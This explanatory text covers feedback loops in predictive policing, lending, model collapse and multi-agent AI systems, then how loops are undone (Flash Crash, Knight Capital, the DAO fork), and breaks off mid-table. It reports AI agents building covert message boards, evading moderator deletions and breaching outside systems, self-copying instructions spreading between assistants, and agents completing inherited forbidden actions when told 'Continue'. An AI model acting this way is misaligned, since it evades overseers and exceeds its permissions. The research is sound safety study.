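Ensign and colleagues model this with a Pólya urn, a standard device in probability theory. The urn holds red balls for crimes recorded in North and black balls for crimes recorded in South. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. The draw stands for the patrol and the added ball for the crime it finds. (A patrol that finds nothing adds no ball.)

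Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate and the record starts with one crime in each. In the run below, the first three crimes found all happen to be in North.

| Crimes found | Record, North to South | Chance that the next patrol goes North | Chance that North gets most patrols in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 87.5% |
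| 3 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 93.75% |

This run is not unusual, since half of all runs begin with three finds in the same district. If the officer chose districts by tossing a coin, a quarter would.

North's share of the record eventually settles, but at a different level in each run. If the record starts with one crime in each district, every long-run share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. In general, the long-run share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts.

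This is path dependence, as with the location of a termite pillar, and collecting more data does not help. If North has 67 per cent of the record, it gets 67 per cent of the patrols and, on average, 67 per cent of the new finds. The loop gain is 1, so on average an early imbalance neither grows nor fades. Early luck could also affect Chen and colleagues' self-written memory stores, although the model's answers, rather than random draws, determined what was stored.

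### When one district has slightly more crime

Ensign and colleagues prove that if the two districts' crime rates differ at all in the urn model, the district with more crime ends up with all the patrols. In their example, a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11 per cent chance in the other.

If South is the district with 11 per cent and patrols start out evenly split, South supplies 52.4 per cent of the finds, its true share of the crime. Once South gets 52.4 per cent of the patrols, it supplies 54.8 per cent of the finds, because the record now reflects both its higher crime rate and its extra patrols. Each further shift in patrols adds to the next.

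The proof applies to an endless run, however, and a one-point difference shifts the record extremely slowly. If the record starts with 100 crimes in each district, in a typical run police must find about 14,000 more crimes before South has 60 per cent of the record, and trillions more before it has 90 per cent. No police force will record enough crimes for a one-point difference to give one district nearly the whole record. A larger difference or an unbalanced starting record matters far more in practice.

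Oakland's drug crime records were very unbalanced across regions. Ensign and colleagues used data that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had assembled for an earlier study. The region with the most recorded incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen region had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimates based on public health surveys put daily drug offences in those regions at 3.69 and 2.36, a ratio of only 1.6 to 1.

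The researchers ran their urn 1,000 times over 1,000 simulated days. Patrols ended up going only to the busiest region, although it had just 61 per cent of the estimated crime in this comparison, and 56.7 per cent when compared with the region with the second-most incidents. To imitate PredPol's limited memory, they gave each old record a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every day. Unlike the evaporation of an ant trail, this did not weaken the loop, because both regions lost records at the same rate and their shares stayed the same.

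Reports from residents damped the feedback. With reports and patrol finds weighted equally, the paper's formula puts the busiest region's long-run share at about 66 per cent when it should be 61, or 60 when it should be 56.7. The error is modest, but the calculation assumes that residents report crimes in proportion to how often they happen. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and drug use seldom has a victim who would call the police.

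A further test ran Lum and Isaac's version of PredPol's forecasting method for 300 simulated years. The patrol shares varied wildly and did not settle at the right levels.

The past incidents in this work come from Oakland's records, but the patrols and the incidents they later find are all simulated. Lum and Isaac had asked what would happen if Oakland used PredPol. The results establish how the loop works under stated rules, but not that any city's patrols followed this course.

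### Counting a find less where patrols were likely

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that filters the forecasting software's input without changing the software itself. If the software had a 90 per cent chance of sending the officer to North and a 10 per cent chance of sending the officer to South, the filter would discard a crime found in North with 90 per cent probability and one found in South with 10 per cent probability.

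Over 1,000 days with these chances, North gets 900 patrols and South 100. At crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the officer records 90 crimes in North and 11 in South. After filtering, about 9 and 9.9 remain, which matches the true ratio of 10 to 11. Filtering discards more than four-fifths of the recorded crimes. A related method from survey statistics keeps them all and divides each area's count by its chance of a patrol, giving 90 / 0.9 = 100 for North and 11 / 0.1 = 110 for South.

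In the simulations, the corrected urn approached the right shares. PredPol's forecasts with the correction fluctuated around them but remained noisy.

The method requires each district's probability of being patrolled on the day of each discovery. The software already calculates this probability, but if officers often ignore the plan, the department needs logs of where they went. It also has to record whether a patrol or a resident reported each incident, because residents' reports don't need to be weighted down. Every district must keep some chance of being patrolled, because weighting can't correct for incidents that patrols had no chance to discover.

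Even with the correction, the software estimates how often patrols find crime rather than how often crime occurs. If officers search people more readily in one district, they will find more crime per visit there, and the correction will preserve that difference.

24 Канал's *Камеры, алгоритмы и полиция* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of South Florida and the police in Sarasota began a pilot in February 2026 to predict crime patterns and help place patrols in real time. A pilot is a good time to start logging patrol probabilities, because they are hard to reconstruct later.

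The same article describes a broader shift from forecasting crime to investigating it. Britain launched a national centre called PoliceAI in June 2026, with £75 million over three years. The early successes officials cite are in searching video and translating documents. RUSI's *Police.AI* (2026) still lists predictive analytics among the tools on offer.

Other systems select people instead of places. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relays a 404 Media report from September 2026 that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If what officers find in these cars shapes later selections, the same bias can arise, because nobody knows what they would have found in the cars they didn't stop.

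### Predictions that change the outcome

In the urn model, patrols change the record of crime but not crime itself. Some predictions also change the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who give this example in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and work out when repeated retraining on the resulting data converges.

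A formula written for a biased coin can also describe lending. Suppose 70 per cent of a group of borrowers default at ordinary interest rates, and each percentage point by which the bank's forecast exceeds 50 adds 0.2 points to the default rate. The bank forecasts 70 per cent and raises its interest rates, so 74 per cent default. It retrains and forecasts 74, and 74.8 per cent default. The forecasts approach 75 per cent, and the remaining gap shrinks to a fifth each time (5 points, then 1, then 0.2), so the loop gain is 0.2.

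For the general case, let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once people use it. Perdomo and colleagues call the data ε-sensitive if

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

for any two versions θ and θ′ of the model. A small ε means that a change in the model has little effect on the data. Retraining then converges to a single stable model if

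ε < γ / β

Here γ (gamma) measures how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its lowest point, and so how firmly the data determine the best settings. β (beta) limits how much a change in the data or the settings can alter the slope of that error. Retraining settles if the model affects the data weakly enough, relative to how firmly the data determine the model. Each round multiplies the gap between two versions of the model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain.

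When the condition fails, retraining may keep changing the model forever. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is 50 per cent or more, and crowd onto it otherwise. If the model forecasts a jam, drivers avoid the road and it empties. After retraining on data from the empty road, the model forecasts no jam, so drivers crowd onto it again.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that γ/β is also a sharp threshold for gradient descent, which improves a model in small steps. Some systems beyond the threshold still settle, but no guarantee can cover all of them. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), the condition is easier to meet if a share α of the data does not respond to the model, because the limit on the gain falls to (1 − α)εβ/γ. If half the data are unaffected, the rest can be twice as sensitive.

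A loop that settles can still cause harm. At its stable point, the bank forecasts a 75 per cent default rate and 75 per cent of borrowers default, so checking its accuracy would reveal no problem, although its forecasts caused five percentage points of those defaults. The stable model also does not have the smallest possible error. A forecast of 83 per cent would have a smaller error, the smallest possible, even though 77 per cent of borrowers would then default, because each borrower's outcome is easier to predict when the default rate is further from 50 per cent.

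Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model always produces the same data, whatever happened before. The policing urn breaks this assumption because its record keeps every earlier find, so their guarantee of a single stable point does not rule out path dependence there. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the guarantee disappears if any assumption fails. Large neural networks, including language models, generally do not meet the condition on γ, so the evidence for language models has to come from experiments and simpler mathematical models.

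### Language models that learn from earlier models' text

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, and models now write some of that text. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a decline, called model collapse, that occurs when each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output. Rare content disappears early on. Later, the output loses most of its variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

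Sampling alone can remove rare words from the training data. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of the training text, and a model learns that frequency perfectly. If the model then writes 1,000 words, there is a 37 per cent chance that the word will not appear. If it doesn't, a successor trained only on this text cannot learn the word, and neither can later generations trained the same way. Real models add further errors because they never learn the frequencies perfectly.

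The researchers tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on a collection of articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and trained the next generation on those continuations. They then measured each generation's perplexity on the original test text, where a lower score means the model predicts the text better. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations trained without real text did worse, losing "from 20 to 28 perplexity points".

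By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When each generation was also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance dropped only slightly.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected to the assumption that new text replaces old. They argue that model-written text on the web mostly accumulates alongside what people wrote earlier. They trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories. For each new generation of models, they either replaced the previous stories with newly generated ones or added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

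The error on test stories rose from one generation to the next for every model when data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when data accumulated. Accumulation also gives later models more text to learn from, so the researchers tried replacing the data with a purely synthetic collection as large as the accumulated one. Performance still got worse, though more slowly, which suggests that both the amount of data and keeping the original stories mattered.

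They explain the difference with a much simpler model, a straight-line fit in which each generation adds new random noise. The table gives the error relative to the first generation, which learns from real data.

| Generation | Old data replaced | Replaced, but with a growing synthetic set | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

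When each generation's data replace the earlier data, the error after n generations is n times the original. When the data accumulate instead, the error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times the original, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The data from generation i make up only 1/i of the collection when they arrive, so their noise is scaled by 1/i and its contribution to the squared error by 1/i².

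The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found serious damage when no original data remained, and in Shumailov and colleagues' test, keeping a tenth of the original data prevented most of it. They differ mainly over whether the web is more like a dataset in which generated text replaces the original data or one in which it accumulates alongside it. Accumulation is closer to how the web grows, but developers don't train on everything ever published, and old pages disappear.

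How models generate text also affects how quickly later models degrade. Shumailov and colleagues generated text by searching for likely continuations, which probably sped up the loss of rare text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that when generated stories replaced the earlier training data, error rose faster if they set their models to produce more predictable stories.

Accumulation also worked less well outside language. In an experiment with generated faces, keeping the old images slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared.

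### What counts as collapse

Whether accumulating data prevents model collapse depends on how collapse is defined. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who identify four different phenomena that researchers have called model collapse, say that accumulation "avoids" collapse when error stays bounded. But a model can meet this standard and still lose rare details. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds that average error over many runs offers limited guidance, because a developer trains one sequence of models and needs to know what can happen to that one.

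How long collapse takes also depends on how it is defined. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, calculate how many generations pass, with full replacement, until only one of the original possibilities remains. For N equally likely possibilities and D samples per generation, the expected number is proportional to D × log(N). If this simple model is taken at face value, total collapse with millions of samples is so remote that they see "virtually no present threat" in it. By contrast, the one-in-1,000 word above had a 37 per cent chance of vanishing in a single generation, though a larger sample would have lowered that chance.

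By 2026, researchers broadly agreed that training each generation of models only on the previous generation's output damages the models. The thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves this for a simple statistical model and argues that even 1 per cent of real data changes the result. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes continuing to use human data as the standard remedy.

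The effect of small amounts of synthetic data remains contested. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion can cause collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent can stop a model from improving further. This is compatible with the claim about 1 per cent of real data because the two results measure different things. Some real data can keep error from growing without limit over the generations, even if the synthetic data keeps it from falling as far as it would with real data alone. A model's error can therefore stop rising and still not fall when more data of the same mixture is added.

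Average scores may also hide losses. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) examined the separate skills Meta's Llama 3 8B used on school mathematics problems. Further training on accumulated synthetic data tended to strengthen skills the model already had and weaken those it had barely learned. So accumulation does not protect every ability in this kind of training, even if it keeps overall error bounded. Rewards can similarly reinforce existing habits, as OpenAI suspects happened with its agents' improvised communication.

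Developers could reduce the problem by identifying model-written text and giving it less weight, much as the policing correction gives less weight to crimes found where patrols were likely. This is harder with text because a web page seldom records whether a person or a model wrote it, while police software can log the probability of each patrol. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that AI companies share information about what their models produce, and expect text collected before models were widely used to become more valuable.

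Using automatic detectors to filter machine-generated text out of training data is risky. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that they may mistake unusual human writing for machine output and remove it. The risk is greatest for languages with little written material online, because they are already rare in the training data and a modest amount of generated text can exceed what their speakers have written.

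## When a loop grows, settles or dies out, and why that is hard to predict

Keeping real text in the training data can stop language models from getting steadily worse, but nothing in the two Amazon sellers' rules would have stopped the price of the fly book from rising. The table compares nine loops by features that might explain such differences. An asterisk marks loops that researchers studied only in simulations or experiments.

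| Loop | Trace | Lifetime | Reader | Time per round | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book prices on Amazon | A price | About a day | The rival's program | One day | Probably a person |
| Package-store board at OpenAI | Messages, files, passwords | Until someone wipes the store | Other agents in the test | Minutes to hours | The number of agents OpenAI started, then a sudden stop |
| Wiki posts | Answers, sources, tips | Until a moderator deletes them | Agents with the same questions | Minutes | Probably OpenAI staff |
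| An agent's memory store* | Earlier answers | The whole experiment | The same model | One question | Very little: most stores ended near one extreme |
| Insecure code* | Examples to copy | Until someone rewrites them | The next coding agent | One change to the program | Agents that write secure code anyway, and repairs |
| E-mini sale, 2010 | Trading volume and prices | One minute for volume | The fund's program and other traders | Seconds to a minute | A five-second pause and returning buyers |
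| Learning price programs* | A price | One period | The rival program | One period | Customers who refuse to buy |
| Police patrols* | Crime records | Permanent, or about 100 days | The patrol software | One day | Residents' reports |
| Model training* | Generated text | Until developers replace the dataset | The next model | One model generation | Real text in the training data |

Whether a loop grows depends on how many readers a trace reaches while it lasts and what they do with it. A long lifetime is neither necessary nor sufficient. An Amazon price lasted a day and an E-mini volume figure lasted a minute, but both loops grew quickly because each round produced a larger number than the last. The notes that agents left on Wikimedia's servers stayed up for months without any known effect on other agents.

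### Readers and copies

The reproduction number, R, the counterpart of loop gain for traces that can be counted, combines these two factors:

R = number of agents that read the trace × share of them that leave a similar one

Suppose 20 agents read each trace before somebody deletes it, and 4 per cent of them leave a similar one. Each trace then leads on average to 0.8 new ones, so R is 0.8. Those lead to 0.64 more, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … equals 1 / (1 − 0.8), so there will be on average five traces in all, including the first. If 6 per cent of readers leave a trace, R is 1.2. The tenth round then produces on average 1.2¹⁰, or about six, new traces for each one at the start, and later rounds produce more.

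A new version of a model could easily make this difference, and a tester could easily miss it. The tester would have to watch about 1,900 readers of each version to reliably tell a rate of 4 per cent from one of 6 per cent.

R can rise above 1 without any change to the model. At 4 per cent, this happens once a trace has more than 25 readers. An operator who runs 50 per cent more agents gives each trace 30 readers instead of 20, which raises R from 0.8 to 1.2. Leaving each trace up 50 per cent longer has the same effect if readers arrive at a steady rate.

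R is also only an average. Even when R is 1.2, the chance that none of the first trace's 20 readers copies it is 29 per cent, and a single first trace eventually dies out about two times in three. If one message dies out in a test, that is therefore weak evidence that the next one will. With five independent first traces, the chance that at least one keeps spreading is about 86 per cent.

### Measured values

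*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures how a self-copying instruction spread among language-model assistants after researchers planted it in documents that the assistants' simulated users shared. In 12 runs with 30 assistants each, assistants that picked up the instruction early passed it to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, depending on the model. This average, called the reproduction number, was below 1 for assistants that picked up the instruction later, mainly because few unaffected assistants remained.

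Individual assistants varied widely around these averages. Of the affected assistants, 53 per cent did not pass the instruction on, while the fifth that spread it most caused 69 per cent of the transmissions. The highest average, 2.1 for Kimi K2.6, is based on only 25 assistants, one of which affected 19 others. Without that one, the average would be about 1.4.

A loop can also resume after it seems to have died out. In one run, a line of transmission stalled for 23 of the run's 50-odd time steps. It then reached five more assistants because documents from earlier in the line were still circulating.

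The choice of model can determine whether an idea spreads. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. In one experiment, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages, and then kept only their files. If an agent passes an idea on in a fraction p of its meetings, the idea spreads when each agent has more than 1/p meetings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the ideas every time, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model's general ability therefore did not predict how susceptible it was.

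How readily the idea spread also depended on where agents saved it. Agents that wrote it into a file that their software loads as standing instructions infected the next agent in 55 per cent of meetings. Agents that saved it elsewhere did so in only 17 per cent, often because they never mentioned it. By the 1/p rule, each agent must have about two meetings for the idea to keep spreading in the first case, and about six in the second.

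### First occurrence, spread and recovery

OpenAI's incidents led researchers at the Chinese company Tencent to ask how a group of agents can get out of control when its members rarely misbehave on their own. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (September 2026), Wu, Ying and colleagues treat such a loss of control as an epidemic with three separate processes.

In the first, which they call accidental mutation, an agent starts doing something unsafe without having picked it up from another agent. If this happens with probability p at each decision, the chance of at least one case in M independent decisions is

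1 − (1 − p)^M

If p is one in 10,000, a test of 20 decisions will almost certainly show no cases, but 10,000 decisions have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one.

The second process is contagion, which requires both a path to another agent and a recipient that adopts the unsafe plan. The third is recovery, in which an agent corrects itself. For spread, isolating or resetting an agent has the same effect as recovery, because either one limits how long the agent can pass the plan on:

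R = handovers per hour × hours until the agent recovers or someone isolates it × share of recipients that adopt the plan

Suppose an unsafe agent hands its work to one other agent an hour, and 40 per cent of recipients adopt the plan. If the agent continues for three hours, an average of 1.2 recipients adopt the plan, so R is 1.2. If someone stops the agent after two hours, R is 0.8. Making first occurrences rarer makes outbreaks less frequent, but it does not change R, so the outbreaks that do start are no smaller.

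Wu and colleagues tested adoption with 20 simulated jobs, such as processing refunds, releasing software and handling medical data. In each job, the agent had two tools for inspecting the case, one for a forbidden action and one for resolving the case safely. Every model got each job in three versions: an ordinary task, a direct request for the forbidden action, and unfinished work. In the unfinished version, an earlier agent had inspected the case and was about to take the forbidden action, and the new agent's only instruction was "Continue". A log outside the agent's control recorded its actions.

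| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Unfinished unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

GLM-5.3 Flash usually refused to carry out the forbidden action when asked directly, but did so in four times the share of jobs when the action looked like work in progress.

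Cutting the earlier agent's work short lowered these rates. When GLM-5.3 Flash received only the first 25, 50 or 75 per cent of that work, its rate fell from 40 per cent to 5, 20 and 5 per cent respectively. All six harmful runs were among the 22, out of 60, in which the shortened history ended with a complete tool command. DeepSeek's rate fell from 85 per cent to zero, but it never resolved a case safely, as all 60 of its runs timed out or ended with the job unfinished.

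The researchers also examined 14 setups for running agents, looking for paths between test runs that were supposed to be separate. With the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a coding tool, a program in one container (a closed-off software environment) could read fresh data from another container once it had that container's address. Giving each container its own network, as the tool Harbor does, blocked this path, and so did switching the network off.

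These results each cover only part of an epidemic, and nobody observed a whole one. Each model did each version of a job only once, so even a result of zero in 20 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 14 per cent. A modified Qwen model with weakened safeguards wrote all the unsafe histories, and natural ones may be less persuasive. The study did not measure recovery or whether recipients passed the plan on, so its rates alone are not enough to calculate R. Wu and colleagues propose isolating affected agents and training agents to recheck inherited plans, but tested neither.

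### How far the comparison with disease holds

An agent reads a message and decides what to do about it, whereas people do not choose whether to catch measles. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a short warning about self-spreading ideas to agents' instructions, almost none of the agents adopted such ideas. Some of the warned agents even persuaded the agent that had contacted them to delete the idea from its files. Recovery can therefore spread from one agent to another, as warnings about a risky test did on OpenAI's board.

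An agent's situation affects whether it passes an idea on. Agents with coding tasks were less likely to do so, mostly because they got distracted. On an imitation of a social network for agents, the ideas failed to spread even when the researchers tried to adapt them to the site, because agents were more suspicious there and unrelated posts diluted the message. By contrast, most of OpenAI's agents were stuck on the same test and looking for help when they read their board.

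A trace can also change meaning as it spreads. One idea in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiment began as a call for AI rights, including moral standing. Several meetings later, agents were passing on only a promise to treat the next agent as real. This reduced version spread as well as the original, so someone counting infected agents would have thought the original idea was still spreading. In the AI Village, a charity's rejection similarly turned into an endorsement.

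Some loops grow without copying anything. Kozobarich describes how Village agents planning a scavenger hunt for humans kept adding to each other's suggestions. Within five minutes, the plan included buried time capsules around the world, environmental sensors and events across 24 time zones. In an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, agents expanded a 200-word constitution to nearly 10,000 words and ended up spending more time on procedure than on policy. Each addition was new, so there were no copies to count, and the length of the document measures growth better than R.

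Agents can even react to a message that nobody wrote. During the Village's sabotage game, an agent running on DeepSeek decided that the uneven spacing in GPT-5's code was a hidden reference to an egg, the sign of a saboteur, and the group voted GPT-5 out. R works poorly when readers supply much of the meaning themselves, as this agent did. It works best for traces that observers can recognise and that similar readers treat alike, such as a request to copy a file.

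### Four reasons why predictions fail

Tests of single agents miss what spreads from one agent to another. Anyone grading OpenAI's training run of 12 May would have seen an agent fail to find a protein file and leave a polite note asking for it. CyberScoop reports that by 26 May, agents had reached the public internet through a flaw in the package store, partly by using information from the board that such notes had started. Testing whole groups helps, but the results vary widely. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the share of assistants affected when running on GPT-5.6 Luna or Kimi K2.6 ranged from none to all across groups with similar workloads. Across the paper's four models, neither group size nor the number of handovers predicted that share.

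Agents also influence each other through systems that nobody thinks of as communication channels. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), years before language-model agents existed. The paper distinguishes direct feedback loops, in which a model influences the data it will later learn from, from hidden feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world. For example, one system may choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. Improving either one changes what visitors click on, and therefore the data the other learns from. The paper also mentions two investment firms whose models trade in the same market, where a fault in one model can change what the other buys.

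A diagram of either firm's software would not show this connection. A list of the ways OpenAI's agents could communicate would have left out the package store, which was meant for installing software. Wu and colleagues found a similar link in the scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, where separate attempts at a task shared a workspace, so one attempt could overwrite another's files.

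Past data may describe conditions that the agents themselves have changed. Judging by health surveys, Oakland's drug crime records greatly exaggerated the differences between regions. A forecast based on those records could still look accurate, because patrols sent to the region with the most recorded crime would find more crime there. To detect the error, the police would need information that does not depend on where the software sends patrols, such as surveys or results from randomly assigned patrols.

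Finally, interventions change what agents do next. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), OpenAI removed agents' ability to post messages after the package store's outage in July, and agents used directory names instead. Nobody could have predicted this from records of how agents had used files. The agent that founded the new board had probably never seen the old one, so it may not have been trying to get around the fix. But on the wiki, agents deliberately named their backups to escape the moderator's deletions.

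### Loops that can be forecast

A forecaster who knows which signal an agent reads and how the agent responds to it may still be able to predict a loop with only arithmetic. In the case of the fly book, anyone who knew the two sellers' factors and one starting price could have predicted the peak price ten days ahead almost exactly. But the forecast would have failed the day after the peak, when somebody apparently stepped in.

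Sometimes a known rule predicts only the odds of each outcome. In the policing model with equal crime rates, the urn formula gives the probability of each long-run split of patrols, but it can't predict which split a particular town will reach. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' simulations predicted roughly what share of memory stores would go wrong, but not which ones.

The learning price programs meet the condition in the laboratory, where researchers know the learning method and can rerun the market. The studies of German petrol stations do not meet it, because the researchers could not see the software's rules. In the 2010 crash, the fund knew its own program's rule and could have calculated that heavy reselling would speed up its sales. But it did not know how often other traders would resell the same contracts, and it could not have calculated exactly when they would stop buying.

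The boards and wikis are furthest from meeting the condition. Their agents could read any text and respond in countless ways, and nobody had listed where they would find that text. Researchers can still measure how often a model adopts a particular message, as Papadopoulos and colleagues did, and use that rate in a forecast, but the forecast holds only while the model, its instructions and the message stay the same. A rate measured on Claude Haiku 4.5 would have been badly wrong for Claude Sonnet 4.6, or for the same Haiku agents after somebody added a one-paragraph warning.

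## What can be undone after a loop has run

By the time someone stops a loop that nobody predicted, other agents have usually read its traces and acted on them. Cleaning up afterwards can involve four separate acts:

1. stopping the loop, so that no further rounds take place
2. removing the trace, so that nobody else finds it
3. reversing what others did because of it
4. removing what they learned from it

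Doing one of these rarely accomplishes the others. When someone cut the price of the fly book, the two programs kept running and prices climbed again. If a library had paid the peak price, the cut would not have refunded its money.

### What wiping the message board left in place

OpenAI took its package store offline on 5 July 2026, which stopped the loop until the tests resumed. It then rebuilt the store without the message board, but agents had built another message board by 8 July.

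The agents could no longer reach the old messages, but the messages still existed because OpenAI had preserved the old store's storage. Cutting off access before destroying any messages is the right order, because the messages show which agents learned what. Without them, it is hard to find the actions that need reversing.

OpenAI also revoked the agents' credentials, but revoking a credential does not delete what its holders have already copied. During the later attack on Hugging Face, agents downloaded four of the company's private code repositories. The owner of a copied file can change any passwords in it so that the copied ones no longer work, but has no such remedy for the code itself.

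The agents behind the new board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. If training strengthened their habit of looking for other agents, as OpenAI suspects, no change to the package store could remove it. OpenAI later quarantined the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. That restricts use of the model but leaves any such habit in the weights. The surest way to remove it would be to return to a copy saved before the first board existed and repeat weeks of training without the improvised channels. Researchers in machine unlearning are looking for ways to remove the influence of particular training data with less computation, but it is hard to prove that a habit has gone rather than become less visible.

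A deleted wiki page can often be recovered, because wikis usually keep earlier versions so that editors can repair damage. The researchers used these versions to rebuild most of the agents' posts, though a few deleted pages are unrecoverable. According to collusion.wiki, the researchers' site, DSEwiki keeps every edit of more than 64 characters, and another wiki that the agents used keeps those of more than 100. Whether a post survived therefore depended partly on its length, regardless of what the moderator wanted.

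### Trades that exchanges cancelled and trades that stood

Exchanges are better placed to reverse what others have done, because they have a record of every trade and authority over both sides. After the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, they agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices 60 per cent or more away from the last price before that period, according to *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, given to Congress by Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC (Schapiro, 2010). The cancellations covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

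The cut-off was sharp. For a share that had last traded at $40, the exchanges cancelled a sale at $15.90 but let one at $16.10 stand, although the second seller had lost almost as much.

Cancelling a trade can also hurt someone who has already acted on it. Suppose a trader bought that share at $15 and resold it a minute later at $30. The exchanges would cancel the purchase but not the resale, because $30 was only 25 per cent below the earlier price. The trader would then owe a share and, once the price had recovered, have to buy one for about $40, losing $10. Many traders told regulators they worried about not knowing which trades would stand, and the regulators concluded that such uncertainty can make traders less willing to buy and sell. The prospect of cancellations can therefore drive away buyers while prices are falling.

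In September 2010, the SEC approved rules that set clearer standards for canceling trades and left exchanges less discretion, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2012). Two years later, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a large US brokerage, severely tested these rules by flooding the market with orders.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's trading error to a software update. A technician failed to install new code on one of eight servers. On 1 August 2012, customer orders sent to that server triggered an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program was supposed to stop sending orders to the market once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the filled shares and had not retested the program. Another part of Knight's system registered that the orders were complete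 but did not pass this on, so there was no damping loop to stop the program. It turned 212 small customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes.

The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012). Only trades at least 30 per cent away from the day's opening price qualified for cancellation. A decade earlier, officials had been more lenient and voided the trades when Knight sold a million of its own shares by mistake.

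Knight had to get rid of the other positions itself. It owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Popper (2012) reported in the New York Times that Knight lost $440 million when it sold off the shares it had accidentally bought, and the SEC later put the total loss at over $460 million.

They also did not help the others who had traded that morning. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10 per cent. Some investors got better prices than they otherwise would have, and others got worse ones. Reversing these effects would have meant working out what each investor would have done without Knight's orders.

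*SEC* (2012), a notice from the law firm CMS, quotes Schapiro's view that clear rules had given the market certainty about which trades could be cancelled. The rules also left most of the cost with the firm that made the mistake, which gives other firms a reason to test their software.

### A theft reversed on Ethereum

No exchange can cancel a transaction on a blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers keep in identical copies. In June 2016, someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The thief diverted about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth more than $50 million. Developers wrote a new version of Ethereum's software that moved the ether to a program that let the fund's investors withdraw it.

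The change worked only because most participants adopted the new version on 20 July. A minority refused, so the record split in two, which is called a fork. The minority's version, now known as Ethereum Classic, still includes the theft.

The fork moved only the money connected with The DAO and left in place a month of unrelated Ethereum payments made since the theft. This was possible because the fund's own rules prevented the thief from spending the ether for several weeks. If the thief had already sold it to hundreds of buyers, taking it back would have cost people who had nothing to do with the theft.

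### Undoing a purchase step by step

Both Knight's sales and the fork were compensating actions, new actions meant to cancel the effect of earlier ones that nobody could erase. The idea comes from databases. A database can treat several steps as one transaction, so that other users see either all of them or none. But if a job takes hours, everyone else who needs the same data could have to wait.

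In "Sagas" (1987), the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long job into shorter transactions that each take effect at once. Every step Tᵢ has its own compensating action Cᵢ. If a job fails after three steps, the database runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

T₁ → T₂ → T₃ → failure → C₃ → C₂ → C₁

Suppose an agent orders a $200 coffee machine and the customer cancels after the shop has sent it.

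| Step | Action | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
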